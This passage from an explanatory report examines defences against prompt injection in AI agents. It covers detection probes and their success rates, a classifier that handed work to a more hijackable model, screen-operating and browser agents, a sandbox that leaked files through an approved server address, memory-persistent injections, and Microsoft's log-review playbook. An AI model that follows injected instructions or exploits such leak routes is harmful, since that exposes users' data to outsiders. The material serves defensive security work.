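| Stronger | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The probes cut the attack success rate by roughly 70–85% in five of the six rows, but by only about a fifth for Sonnet 5 against the stronger attacker. Anthropic doesn't explain this exception. The probes may seldom detect the kind of attack that works on Sonnet 5, in which case a probe's benefit depends on the model it protects.

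These reductions aren't the same as recall. If a probe only adds a warning, it prevents an attack when it flags the injection and the agent then heeds the warning:

share of successful attacks prevented = share flagged × share of those in which the warning works

A probe could therefore flag more attacks than the table shows. The table also doesn't show how often the probes attach warnings to harmless content.

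Probes help much less against an attacker who can keep trying. Against the stronger attacker, they reduced Fable 5.1's attack success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. The tests are deliberately severe because the attacker trained on the same scenarios and could fail without consequences.

#### One classifier interfering with another

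Fable 5.1 did worse than Sonnet 5 mostly because another safety classifier looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and sends them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses to requests meant for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of Opus 4.8's responses, but in none of the 369 from Fable 5.1 itself.

The 9.26% figure therefore applies to the product with its other safeguards switched on, and is weak evidence of Fable 5.1's own resistance to injections. A classifier meant to prevent misuse had passed the work to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

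The results may also be slightly out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic released another model in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

#### When there is little left to detect

No attack on Claude in auto mode succeeded in Trajectory Labs' test, but this is weak evidence that the monitors work, because attacks on the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, so there were almost no successful attacks for the monitors to prevent.

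The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar automatic reviewer. Attacks on Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic commissioned the test, which used July versions of both products and left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

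### Agents that read screenshots

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click and what to type. A monitor checking these screenshots has to read the text in each image and work out what each part of the screen is for. A "Continue" button, for example, may belong to the program the user opened or to an advertisement. The monitor can judge only by appearance, whereas a detector reading a text file can examine the structure around a sentence.

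Models have been more vulnerable to injections when operating a screen. Gray Swan's benchmark tested Claude without its special protections against injections. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 when it operated a screen, 0.3% in coding tasks, and 0% in tasks with other tools.

Safeguards for models operating a screen were also weak earlier in 2026. VentureBeat compared results in the February system card for Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, the model resisted all 200 attack attempts without any safeguards. When it operated a screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, an attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a relative reduction of about a quarter.

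Browser agents, which can use a page's text as well as its appearance, show how much a better classifier can achieve. Anthropic tested two generations of safeguards on several models, with an attacker that adapted over 100 attempts per scenario:

| Model | Attacks succeeding, model alone | With the old safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
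| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards barely helped Opus 4.5, while the improved ones stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Both sets of safeguards were tested on the same model, which is good evidence that the changes to the safeguards caused the improvement. But the comparison doesn't include results for harmless pages, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came with many false alarms, as it did for the detector that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained.

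Newer models also resist attacks better without extra safeguards. For example, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios run without them. However, the September card describes browser attacks, developed against the older Opus 4.7, that still work on more recent models when the extra safeguards are off.

### Sandboxes, and what they conceal

Claude Code has an optional sandbox that lets the agent read files and write inside the project but blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because most actions inside it no longer needed approval.

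Cowork relies more on isolation because its users are less likely to understand the commands an agent proposes. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The code can use only the folders the user has shared, and login details stay outside the virtual machine. An administrator can make a folder read-only or prevent the agent from deleting anything in it.

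The boundary still has to leave some routes open. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was approved, and an outside researcher showed that files could leak through it. The sandbox had worked as designed, but the approved service could also store files for other customers. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own credentials. It now treats approving an address as permission to use every function available there.

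Isolating Cowork in a virtual machine created a different problem for companies that monitor their employees' computers. Their security software checks running programs for signs of an attack, but it couldn't inspect anything inside the virtual machine, which appeared as a single program.

Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators export records of events in Cowork. Customers who had been able to watch programs as they ran now had to depend on these records, which the company acknowledges are not equivalent to live monitoring because they arrive after the events.

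### Microsoft's playbook for logs

An organisation whose staff use several AI tools may have no way to put a classifier inside each one. In March 2026 Microsoft published a playbook for finding "prompt abuse" in the records that such an organisation already collects. The term covers injections as well as users who try to get around a tool's rules. The playbook has five steps:

1. **Find the tools.** Security staff identify which AI applications employees use, including unapproved ones, and which sensitive files are part of that work.
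2. **Monitor their use.** Software records interactions with sensitive data and looks for unusual behaviour by AI tools. Filters remove hidden text before a model receives it.
3. **Restrict access.** Rules determine which tools and devices can reach internal documents.
4. **Investigate and respond.** An analyst connects the records, works out what happened and contains it.
5. **Keep watching.** The organisation updates its list of approved tools, looks for newly discovered patterns and trains staff to question AI output.

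In the fourth step, Microsoft's log-analysis product, Sentinel, matches records of AI activity, the outside web addresses involved, and file access. Separate audit logs show the prompts and which documents someone opened.

In Microsoft's example, a finance analyst asks for a summary of a news article and gets a slanted one. The joined records might show that the analyst followed a link in an email, that an AI tool then processed the link, and whether the tool opened any internal files. Each event is normal by itself, but together they give the investigator a sequence to examine and a web address to check for hidden text.

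Microsoft's signs of trouble include summaries that are biased, incomplete or otherwise odd, and suspicious patterns in prompts. It doesn't define a normal level for any of these or say how far a summary must depart from normal to count as a sign. Bias is particularly hard to find in a log because a negative summary may accurately reflect a negative article, so the investigator would need to compare the two.

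Once the investigator suspects an injection, the playbook recommends blocking the tool or reducing its permissions, and documenting the incident. These steps can protect other employees from the same link. Someone must also tell the finance analyst that the summary was wrong, but the playbook doesn't include this step.

Microsoft doesn't report what share of injections the playbook finds, how many false alarms it produces or how long an investigation takes. Microsoft overstates the protection when it says in the playbook that, with monitoring and filters in place, hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries". A filter removes only the kinds of hidden text it recognises, and some injections are in plain view.

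The finance analyst in the example used an unapproved tool. An organisation may be able to detect that someone used such a tool but have no record of the prompt the tool built, which is where the hidden text would appear.

### Before the action or afterwards

Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm, while reviewing the log afterwards can only limit it. Anthropic also prefers live inspection because the log of a successful injection may show only an authorised call. It accepts that live inspection slows the agent and misses some attacks.

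False alarms also cost less before an action. Suppose a monitor checks a million harmless actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of them, or 4,000. In auto mode, most of those would cost the agent one more attempt. If they went to a security team instead and each took ten minutes to review, they would take about 670 hours. (The million actions and the ten minutes are only for illustration.)

A security team cannot simply investigate every session in which the classifier blocked something. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Many of those sessions probably involved an overeager agent or a false alarm rather than an outsider.

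Logs cover a longer period than a live check, which matters because some injections outlast the session in which they arrive. If an agent saves hostile text to its memory, it will load that text every time it starts, and Anthropic expects checks at the start of a session to become more common. Someone who discovers the text months later can trace its origin only if the organisation kept a record of what the agent read. Keeping that record is risky because it may contain confidential documents and working attacks. After Anthropic's researchers discussed the February test on Slack, a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack.

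How much to rely on checking actions before they run, rather than reviewing logs afterwards, depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. Auto mode, for example, lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because a developer can find and reverse a bad edit later. Nobody can recall data once it has reached an outsider, so reviewing the log afterwards can't protect it.
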